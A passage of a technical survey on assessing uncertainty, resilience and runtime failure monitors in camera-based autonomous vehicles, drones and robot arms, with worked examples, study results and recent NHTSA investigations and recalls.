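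Engineers can also use reachable sets to design the controller. In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) optimise the planned path and the feedback together so that every reachable state stays within the safety limits. The controller can choose a path where the camera gives more accurate information. They tested the method in simulation on a car and a quadcopter with cameras, and on a 59-state-variable humanoid robot that used other measurements instead of images. They also steered a small real robot past obstacles using its camera. As in Geng and colleagues' work, the guarantee depends on error limits measured from data.

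### Adding uncertainty about the weights

The TaxiNet and racing-car analyses each measure the errors of one trained network with fixed weights. Calinescu and colleagues call the uncertainty from these errors aleatory because it will not shrink once the network stops learning. The measured errors already include the effect of limited training data, so adding a distribution over the weights would count that effect twice.

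The weights need separate treatment when the assessor wants a result that covers other networks the same training could have produced. With an ensemble, the assessor can repeat the analysis for each network. To cover a continuous range of weights, the assessor can choose a set of weights W that contains the true ones with high probability, and compute the states reachable with any weights in W. If the sets avoid failure, then

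P(failure) ≤ P(weights outside W) + P(sensor error outside its limit).

In the lane example, the camera contributes a standard deviation of 0.16 m and the network's limited training 0.12 m. Allowing each error a 2.5% chance of exceeding its limit gives limits of 0.36 m and 0.27 m. If the car's offset starts within the sum of these limits, 0.63 m, it stays within that sum with a probability of at least 95%. Treating the two errors as one normally distributed error gives about 0.4 m at the same probability. The set calculation gives a larger bound because it allows both errors to reach their limits in the same direction at once.

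For a network with thousands of weights, this excess grows much faster, because ranges in one layer multiply ranges in the next. Letting the weights vary within W at every step still gives a valid bound, but it includes trajectories that no single network could produce.

### Choosing a method

| | Markov chain | Markov chain with intervals | Reachability with conformal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | Representative images, independent errors, coarse states | Error rates within the intervals, independent errors, coarse states | New runs like the calibration runs, accurate model of motion |
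| Result | Failure probability of the chain | Upper bound on the chain's failure probability | Upper bound on the chance of leaving the reachable sets |
| Reported cost | Under 0.1 seconds for 30 TaxiNet steps | Over two hours beyond four steps with FACT; other tools may be faster | 48 to 336 hours for 50 to 90 steps |

A Markov chain suits systems with a few important states and missions of many steps. It is fast enough to compare dozens of controllers, and it gives a probability even when failure is likely. Reachability analysis is better when errors persist or when any error within known limits must be harmless, as long as a few variables describe the motion well.

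Before relying on a chain, an engineer can simulate a few hundred rollouts with persistent errors and compare their failure rate with the chain's at a mild limit, such as 4 m from the centreline instead of 8 m. If the rollouts fail much more often than the chain predicts, the chain's state should include whatever makes the errors persist. For reachability analysis, the most useful check is a set of runs on the real vehicle. If a run leaves the computed sets while its perception error stays within the assumed limits, the model of motion is wrong.

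## Assessing resilience

A resilience assessment covers what happens to a system as conditions get worse and how quickly it returns to normal afterwards, whereas a failure probability applies to one stated set of conditions. An engineer can adapt the rollouts used to estimate failure probability by repeating them with larger disturbances and recording performance at every step, instead of only whether the run ended in failure.

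### Definitions in use

Researchers use the word "resilience" for several different properties:

| Property | Typical measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated disturbance | Largest error at which performance stays acceptable | What happens beyond that error |
| Retained function | Lowest performance during the disturbance | How long the loss lasts |
| Speed of recovery | Time until performance is back to normal | How bad the loss was |

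*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of hardware errors in AI agents, defines error resilience as an algorithm's ability to tolerate errors, which many control engineers would call robustness. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2019) defines resilience as a vehicle's ability to reliably perform its mission in a wide range of changing and uncertain environments, which is closer to retained function. Neither definition mentions recovery time, so a car that stops in fog and drives on when the fog clears could count as no more resilient than one that stops and needs a technician to restart it.

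The lane example shows how to calculate the disturbance a system can tolerate from an uncertainty analysis. Suppose the car may cross the right-hand line on the open road in at most 1 in 100 rollouts, and a knock to the camera adds a constant bias that pushes the car to the right. The car has 0.85 m to spare, so it could tolerate a bias of 0.85 m if it had no other errors. But its error already has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and a normally distributed error exceeds 2.33 standard deviations in one direction 1% of the time. Existing errors therefore take up 0.47 m, leaving room for a new bias of only 0.38 m.

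A testable statement about resilience specifies the disturbance, the function to preserve, the time allowed for recovery and a probability. An example is "In fog patches of up to 10 seconds with at least 50 m of visibility, the car stays in its lane and returns to normal speed within 20 seconds of leaving the fog, in at least 99% of cases." About 300 rollouts with no failures would support this claim at 95% confidence, but only for the simulated fog.

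### The resilience curve

A resilience curve shows performance Q over time, where 1 is full performance and 0 is a complete loss of function. The loss is the area between full and actual performance:

L = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt.

Suppose two controllers, each with a normal performance of 1, drive through a patch of fog for 10 seconds. Controller A's performance drops at once to 0.6 and, after the fog, recovers linearly over 20 seconds. Its loss is 0.4 × 10 + ½ × 0.4 × 20 = 8.0. Controller B's performance drops to 0.3 but recovers in 2 seconds, so its loss is 0.7 × 10 + ½ × 0.7 × 2 = 7.7.

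B has the smaller loss, but only A meets a requirement that performance stay above 0.5. The ranking also depends on how long the fog lasts. In a patch of T seconds, A's loss is 0.4T + 4 and B's is 0.7T + 0.7, so A has the smaller loss in any patch longer than 11 seconds.

Sometimes the area is the same for two controllers that behave differently. Suppose the lane car is in the centre of its lane when glare shifts the estimated offset by 0.4 m for three images, so that the car steers right. It drifts 0.20 m from the centre with k = 0.2 and 0.35 m with k = 0.5. If the loss at each image is the car's actual offset, the total loss is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 m for both controllers, because the car drifts further with k = 0.5 but returns sooner. After the glare ends, it takes three images to get back to within 5 cm of the centre with k = 0.5, and seven with k = 0.2. If the car has 0.25 m to spare beside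 the parked truck, it hits the truck with k = 0.5 but gets past with k = 0.2.

Every rollout has its own curve, and an average of the curves can be misleading. If half of the cars drive through the fog normally and half stop, the average performance is 0.5, although no car performed at that level. It is better to calculate the lowest performance, the recovery time and the loss for each rollout, then report how often each measure breaches its limit. Crashes need a separate count because a crashed car never recovers, so its loss depends on how long the engineer continues the curve.

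The score also depends on the performance measure Q. If Q is the car's speed, a car that slows down in fog scores worse than one that keeps its speed without seeing the road.

### The set of tolerated shifts

Deglurkar and colleagues, whose contract analysis sets requirements for single modules, also propose a way to measure the robustness of a whole system. They shift every input x by an amount ε and find all the shifts at which the average cost stays below a limit c:

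S = {ε : E[C(f(p_ε(x)))] < c},

where p_ε(x) is the shifted input, f the whole chain of modules and C the cost. The size of S is the measure of robustness. They express it as a fraction of all the shifts considered, so a size of 1 means that the system tolerates every one of them.

For each value of ε they test, they run the system on many inputs and average the cost. They then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the cost at untested shifts and the uncertainty of each estimate. A shift counts as tolerated only if the model gives at least a 90% probability that the average cost is below c.

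In the driving study, the input was the nearest vehicle's recent movement, which a network uses to forecast that vehicle's path. The researchers shifted the vehicle's last recorded acceleration and steering rate. They tested 15 random shifts, then 20 more that the statistical model selected to locate the edge of the set. Each test took about 15 minutes, so 35 take roughly nine hours.

The study compared a planner that ignores uncertainty with planners that respond to it by keeping away from the other vehicle or by favouring the centre of the lane. Each response used one of two uncertainty measures: the spread of the most likely forecast, or the doubt about which of several forecasts is right. As in the contract analysis, costs are relative to a system with a perfect forecast, so a negative cost means the planner did better than that system. The limit c was 0.05 for the holistic cost and 0.02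 for the safety cost.

| Response to uncertainty | Uncertainty measure | Holistic: set size | Holistic: cost without shift | Safety: set size | Safety: cost without shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.092 | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.005 |
| Keep away | Spread | 0 | −0.008 | 0.036 | 0.004 |
| Keep away | Choice of forecast | 0.084 | 0.029 | 0.073 | −0.026 |
| Favour lane centre | Spread | 1 | −0.005 | 0 | 0.078 |
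| Favour lane centre | Choice of forecast | 1 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.083 |

For each cost, at least one uncertainty-aware design tolerated a larger set of shifts than the planner that ignores uncertainty and had a lower cost without a shift, but no design did so for both costs. The lane-centred planners tolerated every shift by the holistic measure, probably because they relied less on the forecast, but they exceeded the safety limit even with correct inputs. Using uncertainty in the planner therefore improved one kind of robustness but worsened another kind of performance.

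On the runway system, the researchers shifted the brightness of every camera image. The tracker that ignored the detector's confidence scores kept its miss rate within the limit across 93% of the brightness range. The most robust tracker that used the scores did so across 82%, although it missed slightly fewer objects in unaltered images (20.4%, compared with 21.7%). The tracker that ignored the scores kept false alarms within the limit across 80% of the range, and the others did so across 0% to 56%. The simplest tracker that used the scores had the fewest false alarms in unaltered images but the smallest tolerated range, so a test using only unaltered images would have ranked it best for false alarms.

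Some of the reported sizes are hard to interpret. The planner in the second row of the table easily met the holistic limit without a shift, so its set should contain ε = 0, yet its reported size is zero. Presumably, either the statistical model was too uncertain to include that point or the tolerated region was too small to show after rounding. In the runway tests, three trackers exceeded the position error limit on unaltered images, but two of them still tolerated about a fifth of the brightness range. A system can therefore have a positive robustness score and still fail under normal conditions.

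Measuring resilience by the size of the robustness set S also gives all shifts equal weight. A camera system that tolerates a wide range of brightening but little darkening could score highly but be useless at night. An engineer who has a distribution for the sensor error ε can instead calculate the probability that ε falls inside S, which links the set to the uncertainty analysis.

The location of the set can be more useful than its size. In the driving study, the sets for the holistic cost contained mostly negative errors in steering rate. The forecasting network was more accurate for negative errors, perhaps because of a bias in its training data, and the forecast path was also less likely to cross the car's own plan. An engineer could use this to decide which recordings to collect next.

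### Searching for performance boundaries

An engineer who only needs to know where a system starts to fail can concentrate tests near its performance boundaries. The Johns Hopkins work uses this term for places in the space of possible tests where a small change in the environment causes a large change in the result, such as a failed mission. For an underwater vehicle, the tests might vary the strength of the current, the positions of obstacles and the size of the navigation error.

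The search is easy when only one condition varies and the outcome is not random. If a vehicle completes its mission in a current of 0.4 m/s and fails at 0.8 m/s, the next test is at 0.6 m/s. Each test halves the remaining interval, so six tests locate the boundary to within about 0.006 m/s.

Sensor noise and random decisions make the boundary less sharp, because the same test can succeed once and fail the next time. An engineer could define the boundary as the current at which half of the missions fail. At a current where 30% fail, a single run would place that current on the wrong side of the boundary 30% of the time, while a majority vote over 11 runs would do so about 8% of the time. The 2019 method, designed for such random variation, scores the vehicle's decisions hierarchically and clusters the results to find boundaries that remain stable despite it.

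Finding a boundary takes fewer tests than mapping the whole set of tolerated shifts, but the boundary alone doesn't show how often the vehicle will cross it. A current just beyond the boundary may occur every day or once in ten years.

### Fault injection

With fault injection, engineers can choose when a fault begins, then observe whether the system keeps working and how it recovers. For many faults, tolerance is measured by how long the fault can last before the system fails. Suppose the lane car is 0.1 m to the right of the centre when its camera freezes. The position estimate is correct at first, but the controller keeps correcting for the same 0.1 m as the car moves. With k = 0.2, the car moves 0.02 m to the left at every image and crosses the left-hand line after 4.8 seconds. With k = 0.5, it reaches the line after 1.9 seconds.

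The tests give the chance that a fault leads to failure, and engineers have to multiply it by how often the fault occurs to get the failure rate. If a camera freezes once every 10,000 hours and 3% of freezes last long enough to make the car leave its lane, this fault causes 3 lane departures per million hours.

Xie and colleagues simulated hardware errors in JARVIS-1, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. A large language model breaks each task into subtasks, such as mining logs or crafting a stone pickaxe, and a smaller network, the controller, chooses the individual actions. The researchers wanted to save battery power by lowering the chip's voltage, which makes some calculations come out wrong. To simulate these errors, they randomly flipped bits in the results of calculations, in one network at a time, and ran each test at least 100 times.

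The planner's success rate collapsed when about 1 bit in 50 million was wrong, while the controller's fell noticeably only at about 1 in 10,000, an error rate 5,000 times as high. According to the researchers, this is because a wrong plan can misdirect the agent for hundreds of steps, whereas the controller can correct a wrong action at the next step, and several actions are often acceptable at each step. The system calls the planner again only if a subtask is still unfinished after 600 steps, so recovery from a bad plan can be slow.

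A few of the planner's internal numbers are also much larger than the rest. The network rescales its numbers according to their average and spread, so an error in one of them can distort all the others. In one example, a hardware error moved the planner's average from 5.36 to 9.93, while an error in the controller changed the spread only from 7.05 to 7.21.

Two repairs help separate these explanations. One sets any result outside the normal range to zero. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, this raised the success rate with a faulty planner from 0% to 85% on one task and 83% on another. The other transforms the planner's weights to spread large values more evenly. With both repairs, the agent succeeded in 86% of runs on one task even when 1 bit in 100 was wrong, compared with 90% at 1 in a million. Neither repair changes how often the system calls the planner, so the planner's weakness probably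 came more from the large internal errors than from the long life of each plan.

The planner's size may explain part of the original gap. One planner call takes about 50 times as many operations as one controller call, so at the same error rate it probably contains more errors. An assessor comparing modules should consider errors per decision as well as errors per bit.

The timing of the errors mattered too. Errors in the controller mostly caused detours while the agent was looking for trees, but they could make it fail while it was chopping a tree, which takes a precise series of actions. An engineer who injects faults only at random moments may therefore miss the few seconds when a fault does the most harm, such as during a turn across oncoming traffic.

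The experiment covered temporary calculation errors and assumed that the hardware corrects memory errors. It took place in a game where an agent can often recover from a wrong step. In a car, one wrong steering command may cause a crash, so the controller's tolerance for calculation errors may not carry over to driving.

### Evidence from investigations and recalls

Official investigations show some of the failures that an assessment ought to predict. The clearest recent case of poor visibility involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver assistance system that requires a driver's supervision. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that the investigation moved to a more detailed phase in March 2026. By then the agency had identified nine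 crashes, one of them fatal. The new phase covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA plans to analyse six more incidents that may be related.

NHTSA's investigation concerns the software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this software either did not detect common conditions such as glare or gave no alert until just before the crash. NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's responses. In these, the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

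A resilience test of a supervised system has to include the driver's reaction time and measure how long before a collision the warning arrives, because a late warning is of little use to the driver. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 m before starting to brake.

Tesla's own analysis found that its update to this software might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The update would not necessarily have prevented those three, and nine crashes are too few to estimate its benefit well. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, the true share that the update would affect could be from about 7% to 70%.

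In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for many of the quantities that a resilience assessment needs. They include how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after it first comes into view, how long it takes to alert the driver, and its maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. No recall had been reported by early December 2026, and an open investigation is not a finding that the vehicles are defective.

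The crash count alone cannot confirm or refute a predicted failure rate. Suppose an assessor predicted 2 crashes per 100 million km of driving in poor visibility. If the cars had driven 150 million km in those conditions, the expected number would be 3 crashes, and the probability of nine or more would be only 0.4%. If they had driven 500 million km, the expected number would be 10, and nine would be unremarkable. The agency has requested monthly mileage for each driving mode and vehicle model, but those totals would not show how much of the driving was in fog or glare.

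The number of crashes is also uncertain. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. In November, Hill and Parkinson reported further cases from federal filings and questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). A crash that happened with a system engaged was not necessarily caused by that system, and did not necessarily happen in poor visibility.

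A Waymo recall involves a different kind of failure, in how the car responded to a hazard it had detected. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at reduced speed. A test of perception alone might have counted the detection as a success.

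The recall covers 3,791 units of the driving system, and the remedy was still in development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged it. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reported an estimated defect rate of 100%, which is the share of recalled vehicles that have the defect, not the probability that a car will drive into a flood.

Public documents don't always identify which module failed. A later Waymo recall concerns cars that may enter motorway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning fault and the second a perception fault. They need different repairs, but this description does not show how often each occurred.

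An engineer with access to the vehicle's recordings can learn more by recreating the incident in simulation. If the simulated car, given the same glare, always detects the problem and warns the driver in time, the perception error model is missing an error that occurred on the road. The engineer can then add that error and repeat the rollouts to measure how much the predicted failure probability rises.

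## Triggering fallbacks from uncertainty during operation

An uncertainty estimate can also change what a system does while it is running. A monitor computes a score at every step and starts a fallback when the score passes a threshold. The fallback may slow or stop the vehicle, switch to a more cautious controller, or call for a person. Examples include the CARLA car that braked when its decision confidence fell below 0.6 and the TaxiNet check that rejected suspicious images.

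### Missed failures, false alarms and warning time

A missed failure is one that the monitor doesn't flag in time. A false alarm is an alarm in a run that would have succeeded. The warning time is the time between the first alarm and the failure, and it has to be long enough for the fallback to work. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 16 m to stop, which it would cover in 1.2 seconds without braking. If the alarm comes one second before the car would hit a parked truck, the car can't stop in time, though braking still reduces the impact speed.

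A lower threshold gives fewer missed failures and earlier warnings but more false alarms. Engineers often set it from successful runs alone. They record the highest score in each run and apply the conformal rule, so that a new successful run has at most probability α of raising an alarm. Lee and Har point out that this guarantee covers only successful runs in familiar conditions. It also doesn't limit missed failures. *FailureSpot* (2026) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) let the threshold vary during a run, because scores also rise and fall in normal operation.

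### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 95% of the runs that are going to fail and in only 5% of those that would succeed. If the system fails once in 1,000 runs, the expected counts in 100,000 runs are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would fail | 95 | 5 |
| Runs that would succeed | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are real. In general, if a share π of runs fail, and the monitor raises an alarm in a share r of those and a share a of the others, Bayes' rule gives

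P(failure | alarm) = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a).

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate a would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Whether the rate needs to be that low depends on the fallback. A car that slows down for a few seconds on one trip in 20 is a nuisance, but a remote operator who gets 50 false alarms for every real one may stop paying attention.

Tests of monitors usually contain a far higher share of failures than normal operation does, which makes alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in use. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to guarantee that at least 58% to 71% of its detector's alarms are real. The paper allows false-alarm rates of up to 50%, and at that rate a 58% guarantee requires at least about 40% of runs to fail. If one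 run in 1,000 failed, even the paper's strictest false-alarm limit, 10%, could guarantee that at most about 1% of alarms are real.

### Erratic steering as a warning sign

A monitor can work without access to the controller's internals. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) monitored only the commands of PX4-Avoidance, open-source software that steers drones around obstacles. They define decision uncertainty as inconsistent or contradictory commands within a short time, so their score comes from behaviour, not from a probability distribution. The heading was the most informative command because the drone has one forward-facing camera and must turn to look for a way through.

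Their monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They trained it on 17,191 five-second windows of heading commands from normal flight. It reconstructs unfamiliar patterns poorly, so a large reconstruction error indicates erratic steering. To avoid flagging ordinary turns, the monitor averages the error over four overlapping windows, which together cover 12.5 seconds.

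The researchers simulated about 5,000 flights between box-shaped obstacles, but the results come from 731 flights that three of them labelled by hand. The first set in the table comes from a test generator designed for variety, and the second from an older one designed to provoke unsafe flights.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights | 25 | 138 |
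| Unsafe flights with erratic steering | 16 (64%) | 123 (89%) |
| Erratic flights that stayed safe | 16 of 32 (50%) | 43 of 166 (26%) |
| Unsafe flights in which the monitor raised an alarm | 13 (52%) | 120 (87%) |
| Alarms in flights that stayed safe | 17 of 30 (57%) | 42 of 162 (26%) |

The monitor detected 84% of the flights that the researchers had labelled erratic in the first set and 93% in the second. It was less good at predicting danger, because some drones hesitated and then found a safe path, while others flew too close to an obstacle without hesitating. The same people judged both safety and steadiness from the same plots, which may have made the two labels agree more often than they should.

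The false-alarm rate was about 10% of safe flights in both sets. Alarms were more often correct in the second set partly because unsafe flights were twice as common there. If only 1 flight in 1,000 were unsafe, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct, even at the second set's detection rate. Khatiri and colleagues mention that one pilot may supervise up to 20 drones at once. Over 20 safe flights, that pilot would get about two false alarms.

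On average, the first alarm came 50.2 seconds before the drone got within 1 m of an obstacle in the first set, and 42.4 seconds before in the second. Those averages would give a pilot ample time to take over, but they include drones that hovered for minutes before moving on. In one example, the first alarm came about 90 seconds after take-off and the danger came at about 300 seconds. The shortest warnings matter more than the average when choosing a fallback. The simulations also had no wind or moving obstacles. PX4-Avoidance is a conventional planner, so a learned controller might show different warning signs.

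### Failure detectors for robot policies

Podolinsky and colleagues compared several failure detectors for vision-language-action models on the same runs. Their own detector, VLA-TuG, is a small recurrent network that takes as input the model's internal representation of the images and the instruction. In training, they cut off failed runs at the moment of failure so that the detector would learn what precedes a failure instead of its aftermath. They used Gemini, an AI model, to label the time of each failure from video.

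The score below is the percentage of failures with an alarm at or before the failure, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score roughly 20.

| Detector | What it uses | LIBERO-10, familiar tasks | LIBERO-10, new tasks | LIBERO-X, familiar tasks | LIBERO-X, new skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | Internal representation | 75.1 | 47.9 | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| SAFE (recurrent version) | Internal representation | 75.5 | 34.9 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
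| Mahalanobis distance | Similarity to failed and successful examples | 85.7 | 40.2 | 71.2 | 15.9 |
| FailureSpot | Planned actions | 61.9 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 19.6 |
| STAC | Planned actions | 33.8 | 36.4 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| ActProbe | Planned actions | 39.3 | 26.7 | 20.3 | 13.6 |

The distance-based detector performed best on familiar tasks but fell below chance on new skills. VLA-TuG generalized better, but on new tasks with a real robot it scored only 25.8 and SAFE scored 25.1, neither far above chance.

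The ranking depends on how a study defines "early". *ActProbe* (2026) reports that its detector raises alarms before a failure is visible and beats other detectors at early detection on new tasks. The detector uses the size of the current actions and the mismatch between successive action sequences. But according to Podolinsky and colleagues, *ActProbe* measures earliness relative to the length of the run, not to a labelled failure time. Their own measure also has a weakness, because it counts an alarm at the moment of failure as early. Even an alarm one step ahead leaves little time to react, since the LIBERO-X policy chooses new actions only every 0.4 seconds. None of these scores can replace a distribution of warning times in seconds.

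Requiring two signals at once is another way to reduce false alarms. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the sampled actions also vary widely, and it still predicted 91% of failures. A version that accepts either signal alone raised alarms earlier and missed fewer failures, but it also raised many more false alarms. The paper suggests the either-signal version for robots that could hurt someone.

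False-alarm limits often do not hold on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues choose a threshold that limits both false alarms and late detections, and their method returns no threshold if the calibration data cannot support both limits. It returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the limits. In the other experiments, the false-alarm limit held on new tasks in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for the conformal methods. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the conformal methods because they had to supply a threshold in the difficult experiments too.

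### Responding by type or in proportion

A system with one uncertainty threshold and one fallback responds the same way to a noisy camera and a slippery floor. *TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores. The first measures how far an observation lies from those in normal operation. The second compares the robot's movement with the prediction of five networks, which are trained on noisy inputs with noise-free targets so that sensor noise alone hardly affects them. When the first score is high, the system averages five new readings. When the second is high, it reduces the size of its actions by 30%.

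The researchers tested this on a simulated arm that lifts a cube, with 1,000 runs per condition. In the "combined trigger" row, either score starts both responses. The figures are success rates:

| Method | Normal | Sensor noise | Cube twice as heavy | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Always average readings | 97.4% | 89.2% | 64.8% | 57.3% |
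| Always reduce actions | 88.6% | 58.4% | 78.3% | 50.2% |
| Combined trigger | 96.8% | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
| Separate triggers | 99.6% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

With the heavier cube, the combined trigger did 2.3 points worse than no intervention. A gap that size could be chance in one test, but gaps of 2.3 to 3.4 points appeared in all four tests that changed weight or friction. The wrong response can therefore do harm even when the trigger correctly detects a problem.

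The size of the benefit is less certain because the averaging relies on the simulator, which draws five new noise values for the same physical state. A real robot cannot do this, and averaging wouldn't remove a constant bias. Averaging also seems to have made accurate readings worse, since using it constantly lowered success with the heavier cube by almost 8 points. This may partly explain the combined trigger's poor result. The scores' labels are also unusual. Kumar and colleagues call the first score aleatoric, although other researchers use distance from familiar data to measure model uncertainty.

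A system can also respond gradually. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) add a safety margin that grows with model uncertainty. They start from a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. A filter changes each command as little as possible while keeping h from falling too fast as it nears zero. Because the filter has only an estimate of the state, it allows for an error of

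ε = φU,

where U is the uncertainty score for the current reading and φ is the largest ratio of error to score in the calibration data. (With several state variables, each has its own φ.) In the lane example, if φ is 2 and the networks disagree by 0.05 m, the margin is 0.1 m and the car can pass the truck. If they disagree by 0.3 m, the margin is 0.6 m, more than the 0.25 m available, so the car has to wait.

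They tested the filter on a simulated racing car whose lidar network had trained only on small round obstacles. The new obstacles were large squares, triangles and stars. One version took U from a deep ensemble and the other from SCOD, a method related to the Laplace approximation:

| Outcome in 1,000 runs | No margin | Margin from SCOD | Margin from ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
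| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |

The ensemble was slightly better at recognising unfamiliar scenes, but its score rose so much that the car usually got stuck. With SCOD, the car never collided, but the stated range contained the true distance only 21% of the time, so the margin was not a valid error bound. The result was also sensitive to φ, which a single calibration example can determine. Keeping more of the unusual examples reduced the share of SCOD runs that reached the goal from 96.1% to 28.3%.

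In a second simulation, a four-legged robot saw a cube in fog after training on a sphere in clear conditions. With either score, collisions fell from 97 of 100 runs to none. The robot had no goal to reach, so standing still would have done as well. Neither experiment compared against a fixed margin, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from adapting the margin.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) leaves the controller unchanged and alters its input. A Bayesian neural network takes the perception output, such as the distance to the car ahead, and returns a range of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the most dangerous state in that range. If the perceived distance is 30 m but 22 m is also plausible, the controller brakes as if the distance were 22 m.

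The experiments covered 54 cruise-control scenarios in CARLA, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but 45 ended in a collision or lane departure with the real perception networks. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and journeys took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. Its success depended heavily on the controller. It made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third.

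A fallback can also bring a robot back to familiar conditions. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) describes a recovery controller that keeps a robot arm where its camera can see the goal and its vision network can recognise it. On a real arm in an uncluttered scene, one policy's success rate rose from 55–62% to 85–87%.

### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

An uncertainty monitor fails when the model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low, as happened in several of these studies. Of the 163 unsafe drone flights, 24 showed no erratic steering. In the 12 scenarios that Miao and colleagues could not rescue, the true state lay outside the range that the Bayesian network predicted. On test data, that range contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but their safety proof requires it to do so every time.

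On the other hand, uncertainty often does rise when the input is unfamiliar. Yun and Azizan's two scores both distinguished new obstacles from familiar ones with an AUROC above 0.95. But researchers chose these unfamiliar inputs, and a large star or dense fog looks very different from the training data. Yun and Azizan acknowledge that their method's safety is limited by how reliably its score detects new inputs. The evidence supports using such monitors to reduce failures, but a detection rate measured on one kind of shift is weak evidence of the rate on another.

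Comparing predictions with what happens next, as the second score in *TRIAGE* does, can reveal a mistake even when the controller is confident, but only after the mistake affects the robot's movement. With the heavier cube, the score passed its threshold on only 12.4% of steps, mainly while the arm was gripping or holding the cube. A second sensor with different weaknesses can give an earlier warning, as long as the same condition, such as fog, doesn't blind both.

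### Measuring the loop again with the fallback

A failure probability measured without the fallback no longer applies once an engineer adds it. Let p be the original failure probability, r the share of failures caught in time and a the false-alarm rate. If the fallback fails to prevent a share f of the failures caught in time, and causes a new failure in a share g of false alarms, the new probability is

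p(1 − r) + prf + (1 − p)ag.

For the earlier monitor, with p = 0.001, r = 0.95 and a = 0.05, and assuming f = 0.1, the effect depends on the fallback. If the fallback is a gentle slowdown with g = 0.001, the failure probability falls from 10 in 10,000 without the monitor to about 2 in 10,000. If it is an emergency stop in traffic with g = 0.02, the probability rises to about 11 in 10,000. The monitor reduces failures only when g is below about 0.017.

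This formula still treats r and a as fixed, but the fallback changes what the sensors measure next. Fernández Castaño (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification-Based Switching Control Method for Vision-Based Object Tracking*, simulated a drone that follows a car using five object detectors. When the detectors' disagreement passed a threshold, the drone switched from a fast controller to a smoother one for the rest of the flight. Under similar random dust levels, the average disagreement was 6.7 with the fast controller and 5.3 with the smoother one. A threshold chosen from flights with one controller may therefore be wrong for the other.

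The best threshold gave a final tracking error of 0.22, compared with 0.30 for the smooth controller alone and 0.39 for the fast one. This gain is probably overstated, because the threshold was chosen as the best of six settings, each tested on 25 flights, and the thesis used the same flights to test whether the improvement was significant. The switch also reacts late, because a filter smooths the disagreement. After a sudden rise, the filtered value takes about 0.7 seconds to move halfway to the new level.

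Recorded data can also give a useless threshold. When Kumar and colleagues set the threshold for their second score from separate recorded movements, the alarm was on for more than 98% of normal operation, because prediction errors were 5 to 10 times larger in closed loop. A calibration run of 300 steps reduced the alarm time to below 1%.

The final test should run the complete system, including the monitor, the fallback and any rule for returning to normal operation. The engineer can run each scenario with the monitor on and off, using the same random seeds, and count crashes, unfinished missions and lost time separately. The test should also check for rapid switching, because alternating between two stable controllers can make the system unstable. The engineer should set the thresholds using one set of runs and report results from another, with enough ordinary runs to measure how often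 the fallback itself causes problems.
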